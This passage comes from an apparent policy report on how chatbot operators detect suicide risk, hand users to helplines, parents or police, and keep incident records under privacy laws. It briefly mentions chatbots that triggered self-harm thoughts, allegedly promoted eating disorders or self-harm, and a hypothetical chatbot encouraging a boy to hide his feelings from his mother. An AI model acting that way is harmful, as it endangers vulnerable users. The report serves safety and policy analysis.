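In a random sample of 600 Ash conversations, clinicians who couldn't see the software's results found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, or 1%. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 0.4% to 2.2%. The rate should be higher on Ash than on a general chatbot because people choose Ash for their mental health. Peart and colleagues cite a late-2025 survey of 2,000 UK adults, 37% of whom had used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing. Of those users, 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide, and 20%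 said one had helped them avoid a potential crisis. The survey didn't rely on a classifier, but it measured what people believe a chatbot did to them, not how many were at risk in a given week.

### If referrals rise from 10,000 to 30,000

If an operator reports 10,000 referral notifications one year and 30,000 the next, the increase alone can't show whether more users were in crisis. The table gives four possible explanations for the increase and the figures that would help tell them apart.

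| Explanation | What happened | Figure needed |
|---|---|---|
| More users | The service grew from 5 million users to 15 million | Referrals per 1,000 users, which stay at 2 |
| Lower threshold | The software flagged milder remarks | The same old conversations, scored under both settings |
| Repeat notices | 10,000 people each saw three notices | Number of different people referred |
| More distress | More of the same users were in crisis | Rate that clinicians find in random samples from both years |

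Several of these can happen at once. An operator might gain users and lower its threshold in the same month, so it should publish all four figures and the date of every change to its detector.

Colorado's draft would require operators to report their total number of conversations, which would help show growth. But that total also changes if users split the same amount of talk into more, shorter chats. The draft's size bands are too coarse to correct for this, because the top band covers every service with more than 10 million monthly users. The draft also wouldn't require operators to report how many different people received a referral. An operator could calculate this from coded accounts and publish only the total.

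The Ash audit shows how much a threshold can affect the count. In September 2025, the researchers flagged a conversation if the language model marked it in at least one of four readings, which gave 576 flagged conversations out of 10,000. Reviewers couldn't keep up, so in December the researchers required at least three of four, and the total was 224. Only 258 of the September conversations would have met the December rule, so the like-for-like fall was 13%, compared with 61% in the raw totals.

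### Finding the people the software missed

Oduro asks for reports of false negatives, the real cases that the software missed. An operator has to look beyond the software's flags to find them. Hanson expects missed passive ideation to make accurate public reports difficult.

The most direct method is to have clinicians read a random sample of unflagged conversations, but the sample would have to be very large. In the example, there are 150 missed people among 988,665 unflagged users, or about one in 6,600. If clinicians reviewed 600 unflagged users, they would have only a 9% chance of finding even one missed person. They would need to review about 20,000 for a 95% chance.

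Finding no failures in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that failures are rare. In the Ash sample of 600, nobody with confirmed risk went without crisis resources, but Stamatis and colleagues calculate that the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.5% of conversations, or 5,000 in a million. The language model caught all six real cases in the sample, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

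An operator can make better use of its reviewers by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as just below the threshold. The man's earlier remark would be an obvious candidate. The operator can also run a second detector of a different kind, as the Ash researchers did, but it still needs some random cases because both detectors may miss the same ones. Since these checks require staff to read intimate conversations that the software did not flag, the samples should be small, pseudonymised and covered by strict access rules.

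Reports from users, relatives and clinicians don't depend on the detector. A mother may know that her son stopped sleeping after weeks of talking to a chatbot, even if he never wrote anything alarming. But many people in her position won't report it, and medical device regulators also face underreporting. So outside reports are useful for discovering kinds of failure but poor for estimating how often they happen.

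The operator can also work backward from a known harm, such as a death or a hospital admission. It can read the person's earlier conversations, find the signs the software missed, and look for the same pattern elsewhere. Reviews of human services have worked this way. Peart and colleagues describe six British domestic homicide reviews in which practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together.

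A remark can look like an obvious warning once the reader knows that the person died. To reduce this hindsight bias, reviewers should also read similar conversations from people who came to no harm, without knowing which are which. A backward search works only if the operator still has the text.

Scripted tests like the one by Peart and colleagues avoid the privacy problem, and the operator knows in advance which conversations contain risk. The operator could run a few hundred scripted conversations through its live product after each update and publish the share of risky ones that the product missed. However, the clinicians who worked with Bentley and colleagues gave simulated users mixed ratings for realism, so a good score wouldn't prove that the software can recognise risk in real users.

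Combining several methods is probably best. Scripted tests can reveal sudden changes, random samples can set an upper limit on missed cases, and outside reports and backward searches can supply examples nobody thought to test.

### What public incident databases add

Public databases draw on press reports, so an operator or regulator can learn from them about a harm that no detector flagged. An entry often has enough detail to start a backward search. However, the number of entries is not a reliable measure of how much harm occurs.

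One reason is that a simple count gives equal weight to entries that aren't comparable. The AI Incident Database has one entry for the death of Adam Raine, one for OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of users show signs of crisis each week, and one for at least 10,000 chatbots that allegedly promote eating disorders, self-harm or the sexualisation of minors.

Press coverage also affects which cases appear and how prominent they are. Raine's entry has eight linked reports, while the entries for two other deaths that families connect with ChatGPT have one each. Each entry concerns one person, so the difference reflects publicity. Journalists can most easily cover cases with a lawsuit, a transcript or a family willing to speak. They are much less likely to hear about someone who slowly withdrew from friends or recovered after a crisis. One well-publicised lawsuit may also lead other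 families to come forward, so the number of entries can rise in a given year without an increase in harm.

The same bias can distort comparisons between companies. Six of the seven incidents that the database lists or links to on its page about vulnerable chatbot users involve ChatGPT. ChatGPT has an enormous number of users and gets a lot of press attention, so this count doesn't show that it is more dangerous than its competitors. In the tests by Liao and colleagues, Character.AI and Replika responded far worse than GPT-5.5 to the same simulated users.

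## Can an operator know what happened after a handoff?

An operator usually can't know what happened after a handoff, at least today. Only the crisis line knows whether a counsellor answered after the 15-year-old boy pressed its link. The form of the handoff determines how much more the operator could find out.

| Form of handoff | What the operator can observe | What only the receiver knows | What could go on record without naming the user |
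|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed number | The card appeared, and the user stayed or left | Whether the person called | Cards shown, by country |
| One-touch connection | A press on call, text, chat or website | Whether a counsellor answered, and how soon | Presses, and the helpline's total of answered contacts from that link |
| Live transfer | When the counsellor joined and when the line dropped | What the counsellor judged and arranged | Connected or dropped, under a one-time code |
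| Human moderator | When she opened the chat and what she did | Why she did it, unless she writes it down | A decision code and the minutes taken |
| Parent or trusted contact | Whether the notice went out and arrived | Whether they reached the user, and how it went | An optional one-tap reply |
| Emergency services or police | When it called and what it disclosed | Whether responders found the person, and what they did | Found, not found or no answer, in yearly totals |

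### Hotline numbers and one-touch links

If a user sees a card with a hotline number and calls it from another phone or days later, the event log will show only that the card appeared. If the card has a button, the log also records that the user pressed it. But "call" opens the phone's own dialler and "chat" usually opens the helpline's website, so the operator can't follow what happens next.

The large companies have mostly worked on making crisis help easier to reach. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a "one-touch" panel in Google's Gemini that lets a user call, text or chat with a hotline or open its website. The option stays visible for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's Claude shows a banner with helplines from ThroughLine's worldwide directory and a safety-planning tool from the nonprofit Koko. Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews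 technology for families, found that Claude's users could call or text 988 directly from the platform. Character.AI told CrisisTalk that it works with the same two partners, but CrisisTalk's tester needed several clicks to reach their resources.

Neither the helplines nor Koko receives anything about a user's conversations or account, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. According to the same page, the referral banner does not reappear for about two hours after a user has seen it. If someone writes an alarming message at 22:00 and a worse one at 23:00, the two triggers produce only one banner, so the log should also include triggers that produced no banner. Counting banners can also overstate the number of users at risk, because under Anthropic's published protocol the banner also appears for people who ask how to help somebody else and for people writing fiction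 about suicide.

Suppose a chatbot shows 10,000 cards linking to a helpline in a month. 600 users press the link, 500 join the helpline's queue, and counsellors answer 450. The success rate is 4.5% if measured against cards shown, 75% against link presses, or 90% against people who joined the queue. The operator has the first two counts and the helpline has the last two, so neither can calculate the 4.5% or 75% rate alone.

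An operator could learn how many users followed its referrals if the helpline gave each operator its own link or phone number and sent back a monthly total. ThroughLine's directory already has a separate web address for Claude's users, so ThroughLine could presumably count their visits as a group. The totals would have to be coarse, because an operator who knew the exact second each chat began could match the boy's press at 22:33:10 to a particular conversation. The operator of a small app with three referrals in a month could guess who the three were even from a total.

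The operator could also have the chatbot ask the boy, when he next opens the app, whether he got through. The record could include his answer, marked as his own account. If he doesn't reply, the outcome has to stay "unknown", because the people who never answer will include some who died, some who got help and some who found the question intrusive.

### What a crisis line knows

Crisis lines measure their own work much more closely. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 US centres, answers calls, texts and web chats. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, covers about 19.1 million contacts from July 2022 to September 2025.

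| 988 Lifeline, July 2022 to September 2025 | Calls | Texts | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share answered | Rose from about 83% to about 90% | About 82–100%, depending on the month | About 70–99%, depending on the month |
| Average wait, by month | 31–39 seconds | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |
| Share answered by a local centre in September 2025 | About 83% | About 43% | About 39% |

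An operator designing a crisis card could use these figures. A button that opens a text conversation may suit a teenager who doesn't want his family to overhear, but in a bad month he might wait 12 minutes. His text is also more likely than a call to reach a national backup centre, where counsellors know less about services near him. The backup centres work only in English, so people who ask for Spanish have no backup, and there is no limit on how long they can be left in the queue.

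The share of calls answered also varies by state, from about 57% to 100% in September 2025. Alabama's centres answered 93% of calls in June 2026, with an average wait of 17 seconds, according to Alabama Department of Mental Health's *988* (2026). Some of the other 7% may have been answered by a backup centre, because the network passes a call to one after about two minutes of waiting. 988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report July 2026* (2026) lists calls that went to backup separately from those the caller abandoned.

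Some of the definitions make the network's performance look slightly better than it is. *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics*, from SAMHSA, the federal agency that oversees the line, explains that wait time is counted only after a person has chosen a service from the menu. The average wait includes only contacts that a counsellor answered, so someone who gives up after six minutes isn't counted. An "abandoned" contact may be a person who lost patience, one who changed their mind or a dropped connection.

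Even so, a chatbot operator that published the equivalent would be far ahead of current practice. The data 988 publishes mostly stops at the end of the conversation. SAMHSA's quality plan sets requirements for referral and follow-up, and counsellors can call emergency services, but the performance measures GAO describes don't show how callers fared afterwards. They also don't distinguish people who came from a chatbot.

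### Do people use the number, and does it help?

Nobody outside the companies seems to know how many people use the crisis line number. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic don't say in their announcements how many users press the button or how many reach a counsellor. Google says its redesigned panel connects people to care more effectively but gives no comparison with the old one. Anthropic's help page cites unnamed studies in which crisis counselling reduced distress, but those studies cover only people who reached a counsellor.

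Many users who are referred to a helpline probably don't try to contact it. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, report that some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary hospital stay or "active rescue", in which the helpline sends police or an ambulance. Others don't know helplines exist. Saltz and Leibowicz also warn that a chatbot may in effect abandon the user if it cuts off the conversation and leaves only a number.

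An operator could learn a good deal by showing half of its flagged users one card and half another, both with the helpline's number, and having the helpline count the answered contacts from each group. It couldn't ethically compare a card with no card, so it may never clearly establish whether the message helps.

SAMHSA officials told GAO that a surge in texts and chats in June and July 2024 lowered answer rates. A chatbot with a low threshold for handing users to a helpline could add to such a surge and make everyone else in the queue wait longer. Google has promised helplines $30 million over three years, which may offset some of this strain.

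### Live transfers and human reviewers

In a live transfer, which clinicians call a warm handoff, the system stays with the user until a counsellor joins. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs were significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Those handoffs were between human providers, so the result may not apply to software. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no major AI company that passed users in crisis directly to a person.

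A live transfer would solve much of the record-keeping problem. The operator's software could create a random code for the transfer, the helpline could report "connected" or "dropped" under that code, and both organizations could delete the code the next day. The operator could then fill in the outcome field without creating a lasting link between the boy's chatbot account and his call for help.

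Deciding what to send the counsellor is harder. If she receives nothing, the user has to start again, but a transcript would also show her whatever he said about his friends and family. A short summary that he can read and change first seems reasonable, although someone in acute distress may not want to edit anything.

An operator can find a broken link or an overloaded service if it knows whether a counsellor answered, without knowing what was discussed. Concerns about surveillance outweigh the case for any longer follow-up. An operator that tracked users through the helpline and into treatment would be assembling a psychiatric history, and people who suspected this might avoid both the chatbot and the helpline.

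A handoff to a human moderator is the easiest to observe because the moderator usually works for the operator. But in OpenAI's and Meta's descriptions, reviewers read a flagged conversation and decide whether to notify someone, without talking to the user. The boy saw no change at 22:41:00, when the reviewer opened his chat. Listing this as a completed handoff would be misleading, so the record should distinguish between reading a chat, writing to the user and contacting somebody else.

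### Parents and trusted contacts

Since May 2026 OpenAI has let adults nominate someone for ChatGPT to alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The user names an adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start that conversation.
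3. Trained reviewers read the case. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
4. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message that self-harm came up, with a link to advice but no chat details.

OpenAI can log the time of every step and could tell a regulator how often it met the one-hour target. It can't see whether the contact checked in with the user, and the announcement doesn't mention a way for the contact to reply. An optional button marked "I've spoken to them" would let the contact report this with little loss of privacy.

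An hour may be fine for a user who is feeling low but safe. It is very slow for someone in immediate danger, given that a 988 caller typically waits half a minute, so an alert to a contact can't replace the helpline.

Teenagers and their parents have less choice about the arrangement. In July 2026 Meta began alerting parents who use Instagram's supervision tools when a teenager's chat with Meta AI suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. In *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), Meta promises that staff will review every flagged chat first and will send the alert if the teenager's intent is unclear. The parent does not see the exact message, according to The Next Web (2026). Character.AI's tool is less specific. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) describes a weekly email on the teenager's activity, which wouldn't help in an immediate crisis.

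Meta's policy of alerting when in doubt is sensible for most families but dangerous for a few. If a 14-year-old girl writes that she can't go on because of what her stepfather does to her, and he is the supervising adult, he would learn from an alert that she has been talking. SB 1119 makes an exception for such a child and lets the operator offer 988 instead, but Meta mentions no such exception in its announcement. The person who reviews the chat is the obvious safeguard, provided that they look for signs of danger at home as well as suicide risk and are allowed to withhold the alert.

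Operators should record how many alerts they withheld and why. If a company reports 5,000 alerts and none withheld, either no alert happened to need withholding or the company wasn't checking.

### Emergency services and police

Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests an imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in the previous year. The announcement gives no figures for how often responders found the person, found nobody in danger, or made a visit that ended badly. Responders would know, but a company learns this from them only if it asks and they are free to reply.

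OpenAI, by contrast, said in an August 2025 statement quoted by Saltz and Leibowicz that it might refer imminent threats against other people to the police but was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026. That figure doesn't show how often OpenAI went to the police itself.

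### The Tumbler Ridge case

The best-known dispute over a referral is about OpenAI's decision not to alert the police about a ChatGPT user in British Columbia. In June 2025, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, OpenAI's automated moderation flagged the user for describing scenarios of gun violence, and OpenAI banned the account. OpenAI says it considered alerting the police but saw no credible or imminent planning, so the case fell short of its threshold of an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect*, 2026).

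On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, six of them under 14, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) afterwards. CP24's *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account after ban* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the second account only when the police released the shooter's name. The ban had ended the one conversation OpenAI was watching and had not put anyone else in touch with her.

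OpenAI then loosened its criteria. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, it explained that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing a target, means or timing in the chat, and that it would refer the June 2025 account under the new protocol. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, and British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. To judge whether the original decision broke the rule in force at the time, an investigator would need the rule's June 2025 wording and the material the reviewers saw.

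People outside the company still don't know what the reviewers recommended. British Columbia sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September, alleging that the company's review team wanted to refer the account to the RCMP and that its leadership refused. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI has refused to give the province the chat records (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). According to CKOM, an RCMP spokesman said in February that a headline that OpenAI staff "raised alarms" about the user was "somewhat misleading", because the article reported only an internal flag. By September, victims and witnesses had brought 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

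A full review record made in June 2025 could answer much of this. Operators tend to document the referrals they make, but a decision not to refer needs the same entry because it leaves no trace outside the company. Old records also matter because a company can recheck only the cases it kept. *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that Solomon said Altman had agreed to recheck previously flagged cases against the new criteria, although OpenAI didn't specifically confirm this to BetaKit.

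No log could show whether the province is right in its central claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That depends on what the police would have done with a report about a user who, as far as OpenAI could see, had named no target or date.

### When a police visit does harm

*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues that the response to Tumbler Ridge should be more openness about how companies handle such cases, rather than calls to the police whenever an operator is in doubt. At least for suicide risk, the evidence supports caution about involving the police. About 12% of flags from the detector in the earlier example were correct, so if an operator sent police on every flag, about 88 of every 100 visits would go to people who weren't at risk. Human review would improve on that, but even a correct flag is a weak predictor of suicide.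 Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four in a hundred people at high risk die by suicide in the next couple of years.

A visit can also cause harm. Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people with experience of suicidal crisis that active rescue is fraught, especially for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence. Someone who has been through it may never tell the truth to a chatbot or counsellor again.

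A lower threshold for contacting police is easier to defend for threats against other people than for self-harm, because a potential victim has had no say in the user's privacy. OpenAI's revised criteria seem to reflect this. For self-harm, the case for contacting police is strongest when the danger is immediate, the user can't or won't accept other help, and a trained person has read the conversation.

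Litman's figure also complicates record-keeping. Most people at high risk survive whatever the operator does, so an operator can't treat survival as proof that its referral worked. A death doesn't prove that the referral failed, either. The operator can usefully ask responders whether they found the person, whether that person was in danger, and whether the visit ended in force or an involuntary hospital stay. Meta's 19,000 referrals would be a good place to start collecting this information.

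## Do health-privacy laws permit these records?

Health-privacy laws rarely forbid an operator to keep an incident record, and HIPAA, the best-known American one, doesn't apply to most chatbots. The harder questions are who may see the record and what happens when the person it describes wants it deleted.

### Which chatbots HIPAA covers

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, protects even sensitive information only when certain people or organizations hold it. Under the definitions in the federal regulations (eCFR, *General Administrative Requirements*, 2026), the law binds health plans, clearinghouses that convert health data into standard formats, and health-care providers that send health information electronically in certain transactions, mainly insurance claims. It also binds their "business associates", the contractors that handle patient information for them.

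Most companion apps and general chatbots are none of these. According to the law firm Nelson Hardiman, AI therapy services fall outside HIPAA because, with limited exceptions, they can't bill insurance. New America's *How Mental Health Apps Are Handling Personal Information* describes the same gap for mental health apps. HIPAA would protect the remark by the man with the debts if he typed it into a clinic's chatbot, but not if he typed it into a general one. Even a helpline may fall outside HIPAA if it never bills an insurer.

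When a clinic licenses a chatbot for its patients, the software company becomes a business associate, and HIPAA protects the transcripts and any risk scores linked to a patient. The clinic can still use these records to check how the chatbot handled a crisis, because HIPAA allows their use for quality assessment and patient safety without the patient's authorisation.

### Is a chat log a psychotherapy note?

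HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Privacy of Individually Identifiable Health Information* (2020) defines these as notes that a mental health professional makes to document or analyse a private counselling session and keeps separate from the rest of the medical record. With few exceptions, a clinic needs the patient's authorisation to disclose them, even to another clinician treating the same patient.

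A chatbot's transcript almost certainly doesn't qualify as psychotherapy notes under HIPAA, because software recorded it, not a mental health professional. The clinic will also usually want the transcript in the patient's record so that staff can act on it, and storing it there would be enough to disqualify it. An event log is even less likely to qualify, because the definition excludes session start and stop times and the results of clinical tests.

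The transcript of a session with a human therapist is a stronger candidate for a psychotherapy note, and it might count as one if the therapist kept it apart from the medical record. Michigan Public (2026) reports on software that records such sessions and drafts the therapist's notes. One vendor says it deletes the audio immediately but stores the transcripts.

The difference between a therapist's private notes and a chatbot transcript matters most for teenagers. The US health department's *HIPAA Privacy Rule and Sharing Information Related to Mental Health* explains that parents have no right to psychotherapy notes about their child but can generally get the medical record. If a 15-year-old girl tells her therapist that she is afraid of her stepfather, the therapist can keep the remark in those notes, but if she types it into the clinic's chatbot, it goes into a transcript that her parents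 could request. The clinic can refuse a parent it believes to be abusive, and parents often have no right to the record where state law lets the child consent to treatment alone, but someone has to notice that one of these exceptions applies before sending the transcript.

### Passing a clinic's record to someone else

HIPAA lets a clinic warn someone without the patient's consent if it believes in good faith that the warning is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat. The person warned must be reasonably able to help. Under eCFR's *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree* (2026), the law presumes good faith when the belief rests on the clinic's actual knowledge or on a credible account from a person with apparent knowledge or authority.

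An automatic alert fits this rule badly, because a classifier isn't a person and its score is hardly actual knowledge if only 12% of flags are correct, as in the earlier example. The clinic has a much stronger case if a clinician reads the conversation before anyone calls the patient's sister. The incident record should name the clinician and state her reasons. HIPAA permits the warning but doesn't require it, although state law may.

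A clinic may also report a suspected adverse event to the maker of a product that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. HHS explains that the clinic doesn't have to be convinced that the product caused the harm, but should disclose only the minimum information reasonably necessary. This permission covers only products the FDA regulates, so if a patient mentions that a companion app urged her to stop eating, the clinic would probably need her authorisation to send the app's maker a report that identified her.

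Federally assisted addiction-treatment programmes must follow stricter rules, known as 42 CFR Part 2. According to Health Information and the Law's *Complete Overview of Regulations*, a programme can identify a patient, without the patient's consent, to medical staff who are treating an immediate threat to someone's health. Part 2 has no equivalent of HIPAA's general permission to warn relatives. If a programme's chatbot detected an overdose, the programme could therefore alert paramedics without consent, but not the patient's mother.

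Part 2 also requires the programme to record each emergency disclosure immediately afterwards, including who received it, when, and what the emergency was. This is closer to a mandatory handoff record than anything in the state chatbot laws, although it doesn't require the programme to record how the emergency ended. None of these rules protects someone who tells a general-purpose chatbot about their drinking.

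HIPAA requires clinics to keep compliance papers for six years. Under eCFR's *Administrative requirements* (2026), these include privacy policies, proof of staff training, and privacy complaints with their outcome. HHS's *Am I required to keep the decedent’s information for 50 years* confirms that the Privacy Rule has no retention requirement for medical records, so state or other law determines how long a clinic must keep a transcript. A clinic might therefore have to keep a patient's privacy complaint about its chatbot longer than the transcript of that conversation.

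### Laws that apply to other operators

The Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule covers some health records that companies outside HIPAA hold for consumers. To be covered, a record must be able to draw information from more than one source. A companion app that stores only its own chats may be outside the rule, while a wellness chatbot that also imports sleep data from a watch is probably covered. Breaches include unauthorised disclosures by the company itself as well as hacks. If the wellness company passed crisis transcripts to an advertiser without users' permission, it would have to notify the affected users and the commission.

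Washington's My Health My Data Act is much broader. Hanson points out that it treats an algorithm's conclusions about someone's mental state as protected health data. The man's score of 0.91 would count, even though he never mentioned an illness. *RCW 19.373.040* lets consumers have their data deleted, even from archives and backups. *Diving into the Washington My Health My Data Act*, an analysis by the law firm Quarles, calls the backup requirement operationally infeasible. It also contrasts the act with other state privacy laws, which usually let a company refuse deletion on certain grounds.

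California's general privacy law, the CCPA, has such grounds. Its deletion right has so far covered only data that a business collected from the consumer. SB 923, as reproduced by CalMatters (2026), extends the right to data collected "from or about" the consumer. Sourcepoint's *California's 2027 Privacy Bills Explained* (2026) says the change starts on 1 January 2027. CalPrivacy's *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026), from the state agency that sponsored the bill, presents it as closing a gap for data from third parties. For a chatbot operator, that would include a helpline's message confirming that a user got through, or an email from a user's worried sister. An operator can't produce this information itself, and it is often the only evidence of how a handoff ended.

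COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, applies to services directed at children under 13 and to operators that know they have users that young. Operators generally need a parent's consent to collect a child's data, must delete it if the parent asks, and can't keep it longer than reasonably necessary for the original purpose. EPIC includes these duties among the existing laws that regulators can use against chatbot makers.

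The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any record about an identifiable person. Article 5 lets operators collect only the data they need for stated purposes and keep it no longer than necessary. Article 9 bans processing health data unless an exception applies. One exception allows processing to protect a person's vital interests, but only when that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, which fits an unconscious patient better than someone typing to an AI system. Most operators would probably have to rely on explicit consent, which a user can withdraw. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased, with exceptions that include legal claims and duties under EU or national law.

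### When someone asks to delete a chat that the law preserves

Suppose the 15-year-old boy from the earlier example lives in California, and the conversation takes place in late 2027. The reviewer notifies his mother, which triggers the duty in SB 1119 to preserve the conversation for at least three years. A week later, his mother asks the operator to delete everything it has about him.

The operator has 45 days to respond to a deletion request and can extend this once by another 45 days. The CCPA lets it refuse if keeping the data is reasonably necessary to comply with a legal obligation, and SB 923 left this exception in place. The operator therefore keeps the conversation, and the two Californian laws do not conflict.

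But the exception covers only what the operator has to keep. The boy's chats that show no sign of self-harm would be deleted, along with the chatbot's saved notes about him, unless another exception applied. His mother might be erasing weeks of messages in which the chatbot encouraged him to hide his feelings from her, probably without knowing it. A responsible operator would warn her and offer her a copy before deleting anything.

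The operator can't delete the boy's account while it holds the preserved conversation, but it could lock the account and stop the chatbot from using anything in it. It should tell his mother what it is keeping, why, and until when. It should also schedule the deletion, because SB 1119 sets a minimum retention period but no maximum.

If the boy makes the request himself because he doesn't want his mother to read what he wrote about her, the operator still has to keep the conversation, and his mother can still request it under the CCPA. In the text of SB 1119 from CalMatters (2026), the exception for children at risk of serious harm covers only notices to parents, not a parent's request for the transcript. A clinic could refuse such a request under HIPAA. The gap looks like an oversight, and it could endanger a child whose parent is the source of the risk.

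If the boy were 11, COPPA would also apply. It gives his mother a federal right to have his data deleted, has no general exception for state preservation laws, and overrides inconsistent state law. An operator could argue that it collected the chat partly to keep him safe and still needs it for that purpose, but a court may have to decide whether that justifies keeping it.

SB 1119 concerns chatbots available in California, so an operator can't use it to justify refusing a deletion request from a parent in Seattle. A company that applied the three-year retention period to every American child would probably break Washington's law if it refused such a request. The Washington act also covers people elsewhere if a company collects their health data in Washington, so the two laws could conflict over a Californian child's records.

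The Washington State Board of Nursing's *My Health My Data FAQ* (2025) covers a similar conflict within the Washington act. A company that sells health data must keep the consumer's signed authorisation for six years, even if the consumer later has the data deleted. According to the FAQ, a company can meet both duties. The obvious way is to keep the form and black out the health details. A chatbot operator could similarly keep proof that it showed a crisis card on a certain day, without keeping the words that triggered the card.

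| User | Duty to keep the chat | Likely result of a deletion request |
|---|---|---|
| Californian aged 13–17, on a chatbot that admits children | SB 1119, after a notice to a parent or a known death or serious self-harm | The operator keeps chats that indicate risk and deletes the rest |
| Californian under 13, on the same chatbot | The same | Unsettled, because of COPPA |
| Californian adult | None in the chatbot laws | The chat goes, unless another exception applies |
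| Washington resident | None, only a count of referrals | The chat goes and the count stays |
| EU user of an ordinary companion app | None in the AI Act | The chat usually goes, unless the operator needs it for a legal claim |
| Patient using an American clinic's chatbot | State medical-records law | The chat stays, because HIPAA gives no right to deletion |

A court order to preserve evidence can override any of these results.

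### Why removing names isn't enough

An operator could avoid most of these conflicts if it could make transcripts anonymous, since privacy laws generally don't apply to information that nobody can link to a person. But anonymizing works much better for tables, where the operator can delete the column of names, than for conversations, where identifying details can appear in any sentence.

Suppose the man with the debts never gave his name but wrote that he had lost his job at the town's cannery, has twins at primary school, and has a brother who runs a garage. If 400 people worked at the cannery and one in 50 of them has twins of that age, eight people fit the first two details. Anyone who lived in the town could probably then identify him from the garage.

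HIPAA offers two methods of de-identification. Under Safe Harbor, a company removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and phone numbers. Hanson observes that this often removes context that developers need to train a detector. Under the other method, an expert determines that the risk of identification is very small. This can preserve more of the text, but Hanson warns that language models may recognise a person from the "fingerprints" in that person's writing.

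*Beyond Memorization* (2023) supports this concern. Staab and colleagues gave language models real Reddit comments and asked for the commenters' personal attributes, such as location and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. A few correct guesses can narrow the search for someone as quickly as the cannery and the twins did, although guessing a person's city isn't the same as naming them. Models have improved a great deal since 2023.

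### The Crisis Text Line dispute

People may object to what an organisation does with their words even if nobody is identified. In January 2022 Politico reported that Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people by text message, had given Loris.ai anonymised data from those conversations. Loris was a for-profit company, which the charity had helped create, that sold software for improving customer service. Crisis Text Line replied that it had removed identifying details and that texters had agreed to its terms of service. Critics answered that someone in a suicidal crisis can't meaningfully agree to a long legal document. Within days the charity ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data.

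People were upset that words texters had written to get help had become material for a commercial product, even though nobody showed that Loris had identified any of the texters. Some therapists now have a similar worry about their own software. According to ClearHealthCosts (2026), the practice-management company SimplePractice says it retains data to improve its AI tools, and some therapists doubt that clients understand how companies may use even de-identified information.

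The new laws might not prevent another arrangement like the Loris one. SB 1119 forbids operators to sell a child's personal information and mostly limits its use to providing the service, safety and legal compliance. But it borrows the CCPA's definition of personal information, which excludes de-identified data, so an operator that removed enough details could argue that these restrictions no longer applied. Operators should therefore limit the purposes of incident records as well as the identifying details in them. A promise to use the records only for safety would have ruled out the Loris arrangement, however well the data were anonymised.

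### Designs that ease the conflict

The most useful step is to store the event log apart from the transcript and link the two with a random incident code instead of the boy's name or account number. An engineer can then use the scores and times to find out why the flag came late, without reading what the boy wrote. The operator can also give each store its own expiry date and access list.

Storing the key (the file that links incident codes to accounts) separately adds protection if a different team or an outside body, such as an auditor, controls it. Staff would need a recorded reason to look someone up. This slows an emergency response, so the people who handle live crises need direct access, perhaps for a few days. The log still counts as personal data while anyone can readily reconnect it to the person it describes.

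When a user asks for deletion, the operator can delete the transcript and that link but keep the row of figures. If people who had bad experiences are the most likely to request deletion, erasing their rows would make the chatbot look safer than it was. However, an exact time such as 22:31:40 could be matched with the boy's phone records, so the operator should replace it with the month and the length of each interval. The intervals still show that the flag came 17 minutes and 35 seconds late.

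Encryption could make it easier to delete transcripts from backups. The operator would encrypt each transcript with a separate key and keep the keys out of the ordinary backups. Destroying a transcript's key would then make every copy unreadable, including those in old backups. Whether Washington's attorney general would accept this as deletion is untested, but it is far more practical than searching years of backup files for one conversation. However, accidentally losing a key would destroy a record that the law requires.

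Fixed expiry dates are the simplest measure and probably the most reliable, because a leak can't expose deleted text. They also make an operator decide in advance what it needs. An operator might delete unflagged conversations after 30 days and flagged ones after a year, but keep records of serious harm and anything that SB 1119 covers for longer. Short periods mostly lose the cases that the detector missed, as with the man's earlier remark.

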